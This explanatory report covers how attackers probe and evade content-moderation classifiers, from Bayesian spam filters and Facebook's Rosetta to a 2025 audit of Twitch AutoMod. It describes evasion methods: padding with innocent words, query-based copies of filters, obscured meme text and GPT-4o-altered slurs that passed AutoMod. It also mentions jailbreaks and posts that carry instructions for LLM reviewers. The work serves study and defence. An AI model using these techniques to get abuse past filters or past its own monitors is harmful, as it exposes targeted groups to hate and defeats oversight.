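# Language models against platform content classifiers: how attackers probe filters and how fast defences adapt

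## How platform classifiers work and what an attacker can learn from them

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on violations. Large social media companies automate most of it. Facebook and Instagram users post billions of items a day. Meta, which owns both services, reported in *How technology detects violations* that, for most kinds of violation, its systems find over 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it. The main tool is a classifier (or detector), a program that scores each piece of content for one kind of violation, such as hate speech or fraud.

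People whose posts keep getting removed want to know what the classifier misses. Large language models can now do much of the work of finding out, by submitting a post, checking whether it stays up, then rewording it and trying again. Moderation teams use the same models to look for weak spots, label examples and apply new rules. Which side gains more depends on how a platform handles posts and how much of that process outsiders can see.

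### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone uploads a picture with a caption that calls for an ethnic minority to leave a town but contains no slur. Platforms differ, but they generally run the checks that use the fewest resources first.

Matching takes the least computing power. Software compares the caption with lists of banned words, and the picture with a store of items that moderators have already removed. Meta (2022) described its technology as very good at catching the same item millions of times over, as well as close copies. But close copies can be difficult to judge. In Meta's example, a screenshot of a misleading health headline with a menu bar across the top makes the same false claim and should be removed, while a nearly identical image with two words changed is accurate and should stay. The picture in the ethnic-minority post is new and its caption has no listed word,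 so matching finds nothing.

A classifier trained on thousands of examples that people labelled as violating or permitted then gives the post a score between 0 and 1. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The score above which a platform acts is called the threshold, and a platform can have several. It might, for instance, delete posts that score above 0.95 and look more closely at those between 0.5 and 0.95.

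At a score of 0.62, the post gets a closer review, increasingly from a language model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which the model reads an instruction, the written policy, the content, and details such as the account's bio, follower count and recent posts. The model then outputs a probability that the content violates the policy. Engineers again use labelled examples to pick a threshold that meets their targets for errors or cost. The extra context helps with a caption like this one, which could be a threat or a quotation of one in a post condemning it.

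Cost keeps platforms from doing this for every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, explains that a language model generates its output piece by piece, while older classifiers process a text all at once. Platforms therefore tend to reserve language models for grey areas such as sarcasm. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a similar system for video platforms with hundreds of millions of uploads a day, in which a light model screens out low-risk videos and passes only the rest to a more expensive model. An attacker may only have to beat the light model, because content that it judges harmless never reaches the better one.

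Human reviewers handle cases that automated systems cannot settle, along with some of the posts that users report. Meta puts the potentially most harmful items at the front of the queue. Reviewers also mark which policy a post breaks, and these labels go back into training, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Human decisions therefore help classifiers catch up with new tricks, but reviewers are scarce. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) audited 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and simulated a queue in which reviewers took the highest-ranked tweets first. At the staffing levels the platform had reported, the simulated review prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages.

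Language models have taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company plans to pass 90% for some kinds of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta says that in its tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, staff told the Guardian about wrongful removals, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be right, because Meta's figures are averages and the systems could still do worse in some languages.

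If the platform removes the post, the poster can usually appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) keeps appeals in place, and people still make the final decision when a user contests losing an account.

### Moving the threshold

The Twitter audit gives realistic numbers for what a threshold catches. Native speakers labelled the tweets, and on average across eight languages 0.29% were hateful. The researchers scored the tweets with the best publicly available classifier for each language. A threshold that flagged the top 3.2% of scores would have caught about half of the hateful tweets.

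At those rates, a million posts include 2,900 hateful ones. A threshold that flags the top 3.2% flags 32,000 posts, of which 1,450 are hateful. The other 30,550 are false positives, or permitted content wrongly flagged. The middle row of the table shows this case. The numbers of hateful posts caught in the other two rows are illustrative guesses.

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | False positives |
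|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (top 0.5%) | 5,000 | 800 | 2,100 | 4,200 |
| Middle (top 3.2%) | 32,000 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 30,550 |
| Low (top 20%) | 200,000 | 2,500 | 400 | 197,500 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rules. Going from the high threshold to the low one raises recall from 28% to 86% but cuts precision from 16% to just over 1%. Precision is low mostly because hate speech is rare. With about 344 permitted posts for every hateful one, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts produces more than three false alarms for every hateful post, caught or missed.

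Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since overtaken by newer language models, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Many errors were insults and profanity aimed at no protected group, which made up 38% of the posts scored in the top 0.5%. Others were posts quoting hate speech. The human labellers agreed only moderately (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a better classifier would not remove all of the error.

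Meta's published precision is far higher. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the averages were around 91% and 92%. Those figures cover removals across Meta's policies, including easier categories than hate speech, and don't count violations that stayed up. Meta put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, but 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

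A platform that deletes automatically therefore cannot set the threshold very low. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded that the company then acted on less content in a range of policy areas, found a smaller share of it before a user reported it, and had fewer appeals and restorations. Meta attributed the drop partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

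A low threshold is more workable if people review flagged posts instead of the platform deleting them automatically. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that using human review to avoid 80% of exposure to English-language hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They blame the persistence of hate speech more on how platforms spend money than on the limits of detection. An attacker's post can look suspicious as long as it scores below the threshold, so a higher threshold leaves less to disguise.

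### What the poster can see

An attacker normally has black-box access, meaning they can submit content and see the outcome but not how the system works. Each item submitted to see how a classifier responds is a query. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of attacker, who has an ordinary account and sees whether content passes and sometimes a confidence score. The list below ranks the possible feedback from most to least informative.

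1. A score. If a rewording takes the score from 0.91 to 0.84, the attacker knows the change helped even though the platform would still block the post. Social platforms seldom show users a score, but some moderation services return one to their customers, among them the Perspective API, a commercial classifier that the Twitter audit used.
2. A written reason. The name of the broken rule tells the poster what to disguise, though not whether an edit brought the post closer to passing. Users need reasons to contest mistakes, and European law obliges platforms to give them. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes more specific notices for people whose posts the company restricts after a government report.
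3. A removal notice with no reason. The poster learns only which side of the line the post fell on. Many queries can still trace the line, at the risk of drawing attention to the account.
4. A drop in reach. Posts lose viewers for all sorts of reasons, so this is poor evidence. Tonneau and colleagues had no view counts and had to look for demotion indirectly, by testing whether violent hate drew less engagement than comparable tweets. They found no sign that it did. A poster who can see view counts is better placed, but still has to guess why a number fell.

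An attacker also can't be sure why a post stays up. About 80% of the hateful tweets in the audit were still online five months after posting, so an attacker who rewords a post and sees it stay up may credit the rewording when the original would have stayed up as well.

### Terms for attack and defence

The table continues with the post about the ethnic minority.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
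| Evasion | Changing violating content so that the classifier passes it while people still understand it | The poster rewords the caption until it stays up, and local readers still know who should leave |
| Model extraction | Training a copy of a classifier on the answers it gives to queries | An attacker submits 10,000 captions, notes which ones vanish and trains a program on the record |
| Surrogate | The copy that model extraction produces | The attacker tests 500 captions on the copy, where the platform cannot see them |
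| Transfer | The success of content tuned against one classifier when someone submits it to another | A caption that beats the copy also beats the platform's own classifier |
| Static defence | A rule list or trained model that stays the same while attackers react to it | A word list from January is still in use, unedited, in June |
| Adaptive attack | An attack that its author revises in response to what the defence blocks | The platform bans one code word and the poster switches to another |
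| Adaptation lag | The time from the first successful use of a new evasion to a working defence against it | A code word first works on 1 March and a retrained classifier catches it from 15 March: 14 days |

Researchers count attack success rate, the share of violating items that pass the classifier, in different ways. Suppose 40 of 100 violating posts pass unedited, and after rewriting those 40 still pass along with 30 more. The success rate is 70% of all the posts, but 50% of the 60 that the classifier had blocked. Either figure also depends on whether anyone checked that readers still understood the rewritten posts.

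### Platform filters and chatbots

An attempt to evade a platform's filter succeeds when the message gets past the classifier and reaches other people intact. Much of the research on getting past AI safeguards instead concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that succeed when a chatbot produces something its developer has forbidden.

Results from one problem do not necessarily apply to the other. Kath and colleagues point to ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries to a chatbot, on which classifiers trained on social media comments performed poorly. The abuse in it often consisted of elaborate attempts to get around the chatbot's rules, with few open slurs. The two problems sometimes overlap. An attacker who wants a commercial chatbot to rewrite hateful posts may first have to overcome its refusal, and a platform that uses a language model as a reviewer has to consider posts containing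 instructions meant for the model.

### The claim to test

Kath and colleagues write in their introduction that online threats often change faster than traditional safety systems can adapt, and that language models have made it easier to produce abuse that is varied and personalised. They offer no figures there for either speed. The claim is common and plausible, and it combines three statements that need separate evidence:

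1. Language models make filters easier to map. The test is how many queries an attacker needs before they can predict what a classifier will block, with a model's help and without it.
2. Language models make new variants cheaper. What counts is the cost of a variant that passes the classifier and that people still understand, since a thousand unreadable rewrites are worth nothing.
3. Defences update more slowly than variants appear. Here the comparison is between the adaptation lag and the time an attacker needs to find the next variant that works.

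Any of these could be true without the others. Easily produced variants gain an attacker little if one update stops them all, and detailed knowledge of a filter loses its value when the platform retrains it. The older classifiers that Kath and colleagues describe depend on people labelling thousands of examples by hand, which can take weeks, so slow updates are a weakness, though one that can change. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models that it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. These quarterly averages don't show how long any single evasion kept working, which matters because an evasion does more harm the longer it works.

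## Before language models: email spam filters and Facebook's meme reader

Spammers were tuning messages to get past classifiers about two decades before language models could do it for them. Researchers studying email were also the first to count how many test messages an attacker needs and to test whether retraining a filter undoes the damage.

### How a spam filter weighs words

Most of this research attacked the Bayesian filter, which *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described in enough detail for other programmers to build. The filter starts from two piles of mail, one spam and one legitimate. Graham's piles had about 4,000 messages each. The filter counts how often each word occurs in each pile and calculates the probability that a message containing the word is spam. Suppose "prize" occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Graham doubles the legitimate count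 to 20, to make false positives less likely, and divides 200 by the total, 220, to get 0.91. Every word scores between 0.01 and 0.99, and a word in neither pile gets 0.4.

When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

A message counts as spam if its probability of being spam is above 0.9, which is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by p / (1 − p), where p is the word's spam probability.

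A hypothetical message contains three words that suggest spam, with spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Their odds are 19, 9 and 4, which multiply to odds of 684 to 1 that the message is spam. The sender then adds words that seldom appear in spam, each with a spam probability of 0.10. Each added word divides the odds by 9.

| Innocent words added | Odds of spam | Probability of spam | Outcome |
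|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 684 to 1 | 0.999 | Blocked |
| 1 | 76 to 1 | 0.987 | Blocked |
| 2 | 8.4 to 1 | 0.894 | Delivered |
| 3 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.484 | Delivered |

The sales pitch hasn't changed, and a reader can ignore the extra words.

Real spam was harder to disguise. One typical message that Graham examined had more than fifteen words with a spam probability of 0.99, so a word at 0.10 would not have been among the fifteen the filter used. The sender needed words close to 0.01, and those depend on whose mail trained the filter. One spam message did get past Graham's own filter because it mentioned several programming languages and a friend's surname. Those words would have been neutral on most people's filters, so Graham wanted every user to have a personal one. He also expected filters to adapt to new tricks automatically, since a deliberate misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of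 spam than the correct spelling. A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers had begun adding innocent words and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a Bayesian filter called POPFile, presented two attacks on it at a conference at MIT in 2004 and looked back on them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). One attack added random words to a short spam message without any feedback on what happened to it. Only 0.04% of the messages got through.

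The attack that worked used feedback. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 spam messages to a single user, each with random words added and a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its words. (Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report that calls this the "evil" filter and says the inbox was his own.) The second filter roughly approximated the first, and it eventually identified a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

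But those words worked against only one person's filter. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and another programmer in the online discussion *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. At 10,000 messages per recipient, a spammer with a million addresses would have to send ten billion test messages before selling anything. Mail programs could also stop the attack by not loading remote images.

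Graham-Cumming (2004) also described a variant that needed no test messages, in which the attacker collects uncommon words from web pages near the target's email address. His filter classed about 40% of these words as purely innocent. He considered the method practical, though less effective than sending the 10,000 messages.

In his 2006 article, he tried to weaken the filter itself by flooding it with messages that each contained one nonsense word. The filter retrained on its own classifications, so every new nonsense word slightly lowered the spam probability of all the others. Getting 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered took 341,700 extra messages, or about 3,400 for each one delivered.

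### Classification as a game

In these tests, the attacker learns, but the filter isn't designed for an attacker who does. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest as a game in which each side plans around the other. The filter gains points for correct verdicts and loses them for mistakes. The spammer gains points when a spam message gets through and loses some for every change made to it. In the main experiments, a delivered message earned 20 points and each added word subtracted 1, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile.

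The spammer moves first. For each blocked message, he finds the cheapest set of changes that takes the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth. The filter then works backwards. Given a message x′, it considers every original x that the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would change into x′

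Suppose an email scores just under the spam threshold and contains two very innocent words. An ordinary filter passes it. The adversary-aware filter also calculates how likely spam is to look like the same email without those two words, and may block the email because it is probably disguised spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They also tested an attack in which the spammer replaces words with synonyms. The table shows how many spam messages the filter missed at each penalty for blocking a legitimate message. The penalty for missing a spam message was always 1.

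| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Adding words to spam got every message past the ordinary filter. The attack-aware filter recovered completely from this without blocking any legitimate mail, but it recovered only partly when the spam used synonyms.

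The recovery depends on the strong assumptions that both sides know each other's costs, that the spammer knows every word probability in the filter, and that he doesn't know the filter has started to anticipate him. A spammer who changed more words than necessary would not match the filter's prediction.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new approximation of the filter each time. When the spammer's tactic was to add words, the two sides never settled into stable strategies. Once certain innocent words became common in spam, the filter raised their spam probability and the spammer stopped using them. The words then became rare in spam, the filter lowered their spam probability, and the spammer started using them again. A filter that learns only from recent mail can therefore become vulnerable again to a trick it had learned to catch.

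### How many queries it takes

A real spammer can't read the probabilities inside a filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave the attacker only black-box access and asked how many queries it takes to find a message that passes and is close to the one the spammer would ideally send. If every word counts equally, the distance between the two messages is the number of words added or removed.

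Their main results concern linear classifiers, which give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. A standard Bayesian filter that uses all the words in a message is linear, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. For a linear filter that only checks whether each word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. For continuous features, such as an amount of money, the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that works.

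The method for words starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. The attacker undoes the alterations one at a time, keeping each reversal that still passes, then tries to replace pairs of alterations with single ones, and stops when neither step helps. The final message has at most twice as many changes as the fewest that would pass. If fewer than half as many were enough, at least one of those changes would do more to get the message past the filter than the attacker's two weakest combined, and he would already have found that swap.

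An attacker can beat a filter that he couldn't feasibly work out in full. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

The proof assumes that the attacker:

- starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes
- knows which features the filter uses and can submit any combination of them
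- always gets a correct answer about the verdict
- faces a filter that stays the same throughout the search.

On a social platform, the last two are doubtful, since a post can stay up by chance and the platform can retrain its classifier.

A polynomial number of queries can still mean sending a lot of messages. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and let a simulated attacker choose from 23,000 dictionary words. The attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries and 23 word changes to disguise a single message from the Bayesian filter. With only the 1,000 most common words to choose from, it needed 25,000 queries and 34 changes.

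A spammer can spread that effort over many messages by finding words that work for all of them. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. They tested two linear filters, one Bayesian and one maximum entropy.

| How the attacker chooses words | Bayesian filter: words (queries) | Maximum entropy filter: words (queries) |
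|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with known spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first good words that queries reveal | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding 150 words was enough to get spam past the filters, even without queries. Random dictionary words, however, made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the Bayesian one when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to beat with queries because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will do against an attacker who probes it.

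Lowd and Meek reasoned that sending 100,000 queries is worthwhile if it gets 10 million emails delivered, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Their filters used one set of weights for all users, so one word list would work on everybody. Graham-Cumming had used 10,000 messages to get past the filter on a single inbox. When a platform uses the same classifier for all its users, attackers can reach more accounts with the same number of queries.

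Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the best word lists cut the amount of spam blocked by the Bayesian filter by 87%, and by the maximum entropy filter by almost 100%. The researchers then retrained both filters with 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam contained words from the same lists, and both went back to blocking about as much spam as they had before the attack. Giving random wrong answers did not seem promising as a defence, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the results.

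However, the simulated spammer could not search again after the update. Lowd and Meek wrote that "we assume (and hope!)" filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. They left open whether knowing how to beat the current filter would help a spammer beat a later version.

### QAnon and the meme reader

Attackers can alter text in a picture in ways they can't alter plain text. Facebook's *Rosetta* (11 September 2018) described a system that read the words in more than a billion public images and video frames a day. A simple model first estimated whether an image contained any text. If the estimate was high enough, a second model drew boxes around likely words and a third transcribed them. Other classifiers then checked the transcript for hate speech and other violations. A disguise could work at any of these steps, and if the first model's estimate was too low, the words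 would never be transcribed.

Facebook's engineers wrote that people who put spam in images kept adapting their techniques, and that rotated, warped and obscured text was among the kinds that were hard for its system to read.

Followers of QAnon, a false right-wing conspiracy theory, soon took an interest in Rosetta. According to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*, the theory's anonymous leader, "Q", linked to news articles about the system, and followers then made memes and videos with obscured fonts, distorted text and backwards writing. Shoshana Wodinsky, an intern at NBC News, first spotted many of them on the message board 8chan.

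WIRED could not establish whether the disguises worked or how seriously their makers had tested them, and no one else documented more. The idea was plausible, because researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had shown that changing a picture's colouring or orientation could stop the filters on WeChat, a Chinese social network, from detecting that it contained text.

WIRED thought the episode seemed to support keeping such systems secret, since conspiracy theorists had apparently not tried to beat Rosetta before. But Facebook had already published a technical paper, also called *Rosetta* (2018), on 6 August. The known attempts came five weeks later, when Q pointed followers to the press coverage, so publicity may have mattered more than the technical details.

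Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told WIRED that the usual fix was to add examples to the training data and retrain the model, which could take anything from a few minutes to a few weeks. He expected an arms race to follow. His estimate covers only part of the adaptation lag, because someone first has to notice the new disguise and collect examples of it. Facebook could shorten that step by generating artificial training images, including ones with rotated text. Its engineers did this partly because abusers changed their methods faster than people could label pictures by hand.

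A better text reader would not have stopped evasion. Quartz's *Facebook is a perfect place for conspiracy theories like QAnon to evolve* reported that one of the largest QAnon groups had changed a single letter in a racial slur after platforms published detailed moderation rules. Facebook later began removing whole communities, including about 5,600 groups and 18,700 Instagram accounts. First Draft's *How QAnon content endures on social media through visuals and code words* reported that QAnon material still survived in memes, screenshots and videos.

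### Automated searching, handmade disguises

By 2005, attackers could already do much of what they now do with language models. A program could query a filter thousands of times, build a rough copy of it and find changes that got a message through. Defenders had learned to retrain often and to hide the filter's decision from the sender. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) recalled that most people in the field once believed Bayesian filters could fight spam for them, and complained that filtering had turned into a cat-and-mouse game instead.

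Attackers lacked an easy way to rewrite the message itself. Spammers left the sales pitch alone and added extra words to it. The synonym attack in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments took replacements from a dictionary database, and nobody tested whether people would still understand the result. QAnon followers could judge whether people would understand their images, but they had to make each one by hand. Lowd and Meek wrote that a defender might look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into sentences.

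The spam researchers counted words and messages, and Vondrick estimated training time. None of them recorded how many days a new trick lasted against a filter in use, so these early cases don't show whether attackers or defenders adapted faster.

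## A deployed filter tested from outside: Twitch AutoMod

Lowd and Meek trained the filters they attacked, and Graham-Cumming wrote his own. Testing a company's filter is harder because an outsider usually has to show banned content to real people. A team in India and the United States found a way to avoid this on Twitch, an Amazon-owned site where viewers chat alongside live video streams.

Twitch's chat filter, AutoMod, checks each message before it appears and holds suspicious ones until a moderator allows or denies them. Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016) introduced AutoMod as a way to stop abuse before anyone reads it, since people sometimes read a message before human moderators remove it. Twitch's developer documentation lists five filtering levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (strongest), which streamers can set separately for categories such as misogyny and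 swearing.

### A channel without an audience

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, surveyed 43 large platforms to find one where they could test a machine-learning filter without exposing the public to hate speech. They chose Twitch because they could keep a test channel to themselves and Twitch shows streamers why AutoMod held a message.

The researchers ran three bots in their own channel. One posted messages, another recorded the chat as an ordinary viewer would see it, and the third collected the notices that Twitch sends a streamer when AutoMod holds a message. Each notice gave the category of violation and the words that triggered the hold. An attacker wouldn't receive these notices in someone else's channel, but anyone can open their own channel and receive them there.

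Some messages reached neither recording bot. Most of them contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect a site-wide filter removed them before they reached AutoMod. The results below count them as blocked.

From December 2024 to January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages. The main tests drew on four public datasets containing more than 107,000 comments in total. Unless stated otherwise, AutoMod was set to level 4 with its four discrimination filters (disability; misogyny; race, ethnicity and religion; and sexuality, sex and gender) switched on. A channel that also used the hostility or profanity filters might have blocked more messages.

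### What got through

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages that passed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Real social media posts that people rated for offensiveness | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Posts that trained annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3 | 93% | 2% |
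| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets, many of which express hatred through stereotype or insinuation | 94% | 3% |
| All four | | 78% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the harmless ones, so a block was no evidence that a message was hateful. DynaHate is meant to be difficult, but AutoMod also missed four-fifths of the hateful posts in SBIC, which come from real users.

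The labels are imperfect. The researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every rater had found it offensive, and as harmless otherwise. Some "harmless" posts that AutoMod blocked had therefore offended some raters, and some "hateful" posts may have been crude without attacking any group. For ToxiGen, they used another classifier's scores to pick out clear examples.

They also sorted the hateful messages by target and tested each set with only the matching filter on. The Implicit Hate Corpus was too small to divide this way.

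| Filter | SBIC: passed | DynaHate: passed | ToxiGen: passed | All three: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 77.6% | 55.8% | 97.1% | 89.4% |
| Misogyny | 72.7% | 74.2% | 96.1% | 81.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 82.7% | 79.5% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Sexuality, sex and gender | 68.0% | 74.7% | 94.3% | 82.5% |

The disability filter did best on DynaHate. It looks worst overall, but nearly four-fifths of its test messages came from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly. The type of language affected the results more than the type of target did.

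With all four filters on, AutoMod blocked more of the hate aimed at men, Black people and people with mental disabilities than of the hate aimed at the other groups examined. The result for Black people is probably due to an earlier, site-wide filter, which often removed messages containing one notorious slur. When the researchers turned off the race filter, the site-wide filter accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch blocked. The figure was 8.6% for anti-Muslim hate and 6.1% for antisemitic hate.

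Language models could already detect more hate than AutoMod did. The team gave seven of them Twitch's written rules and a sample of 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models, since overtaken by much stronger ones, caught 72% to 86% of the hateful messages, while AutoMod caught 24%. But judging by their scores, between a fifth and a third of the messages the models flagged were harmless. That share would be much higher in a real chat, where hate is rarer. The comparison also ignored speed and cost, which matter when a filter has to check every message before it appears.

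### A filter that depends on particular words

To find out what triggered AutoMod, the researchers took 110 offensive SBIC posts without slurs that it had passed. They replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group and changed nothing else. Twitch blocked all 110. Some blocks may have come from the site-wide filter rather than AutoMod, but the person posting sees the same result either way.

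A larger check gave similar results. The team used a language model to look for swear words in AutoMod's mistakes. They found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages it missed, and at least one in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked. Shukla and colleagues treat the missed messages without swearing as implicit hate, but that is too broad, since a direct threat doesn't need a swear word.

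Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether AutoMod allows such uses, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC, none of them slurs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write positive, educational or neutral sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4. One blocked message said that all LGBTQ people should live freely.

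The 89.5% applies only to 20 phrases that the researchers chose because they were sensitive, not to harmless messages about minorities in general. AutoMod blocked only 2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which are also about minority groups. Still, people who use those 20 phrases about themselves will often have their messages blocked. A moderator can release a held message, but a live conversation may have moved on by then.

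AutoMod both missed hate and blocked harmless speech, although a filter that does more of one usually does less of the other. It did both because the presence of a word is a poor measure of whether a message is hateful. Stricter settings didn't help much. Going from level 1 to level 4 raised the share of the Implicit Hate Corpus that AutoMod caught from 5.3% to 6.4%. Going from level 2 to level 4 blocked nearly all of the harmless sentences that level 2 had let through.

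Twitch also has a filter that viewers can turn on for themselves. In a test on 200 messages, it caught none of those that AutoMod had missed.

### A user who knows the rule

Someone who knows that AutoMod depends on particular words can avoid them, and the hateful posts in the slur experiment had passed when they lacked those words. The researchers also tested whether a user could keep the words and still get past the filter. They took 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod always blocked and had GPT-4o make six kinds of small change to how the phrases were written.

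AutoMod blocked all the phrases in their original form. One kind of change got all of them past the filter, but it also makes words hard for people to read. With the other five kinds, between 58% and 96% of the phrases passed. The researchers did not report testing whether readers understood these altered phrases. AutoMod did better on the most notorious slurs. For some of these it caught every kind of change but one, so Twitch had evidently prepared for variants of the words it considered worst.

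GPT-4o wrote each variant once, without learning which ones had passed, so this wasn't an adaptive attack. A user who kept trying would do at least as well. Automated rewriting, which changes the whole message using the filter's feedback, is a more demanding test.

### How much probing it takes

The audit was large because the researchers wanted accurate percentages. An outsider who only wanted to know what kind of rule AutoMod follows could have used far fewer messages. About four in five hateful SBIC posts passed, so finding 110 that passed would take roughly 140 messages. The edited versions would add another 110, the harmless sentences about 200 and the altered phrases 350, for a total of around 800. At the audit's rate of 0.43 messages a second, sending them would take about half an hour.

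Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed a median of 261,000 queries, but it was looking for a message with close to the fewest possible changes. It also learned only whether each attempt had passed, while Twitch's notices identified the offending words.

AutoMod was also consistent. The researchers sent 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. They then mixed the same messages with 100 harmless ones, and it blocked the same 35. Changing the order made no difference. In these tests, AutoMod came close to the reliable, unchanging filter that Lowd and Meek's proof assumed. Its consistency also means it ignored the rest of the conversation, which a human moderator would use to interpret an ambiguous message.

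Twitch had already limited one way of testing the filter. Its official tool lets developers check whether AutoMod would allow a given message. In *Upcoming changes to the “Check AutoMod Status” API endpoint*, Twitch announced that from June 2022 it would cap requests at 50 an hour for ordinary channels and 300 for its partners. One request can carry several messages, but testing 300,000 messages one at a time would take 250 days at 50 requests an hour. Developers with legitimate uses objected, and one planned to have a bot post test messages in a second channel instead. The audit later used much the same method, sending about 1,500 messages an hour.

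Twitch repeatedly banned the audit's bots, even though they kept to the published chat limits, so the team had to create at least 30 accounts. The researchers think anti-fraud measures caused the bans. Even so, the team sent 300,000 messages, an average of about 10,000 per account, which is many times the number needed for a basic map of the filter.

Twitch cannot easily withdraw the feedback the researchers used, because streamers need it to run their channels. Twitch's *Legacy PubSub deprecation and shutdown timeline* scheduled the notification system used in the audit to close in April 2025, but a replacement already covered the same events. According to Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation*, Twitch was also testing a dashboard tool that shows streamers whether their settings would allow, hold or block a phrase. The tool helps streamers avoid silencing their own viewers,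 but it would also help someone planning harassment check which phrases would get through.

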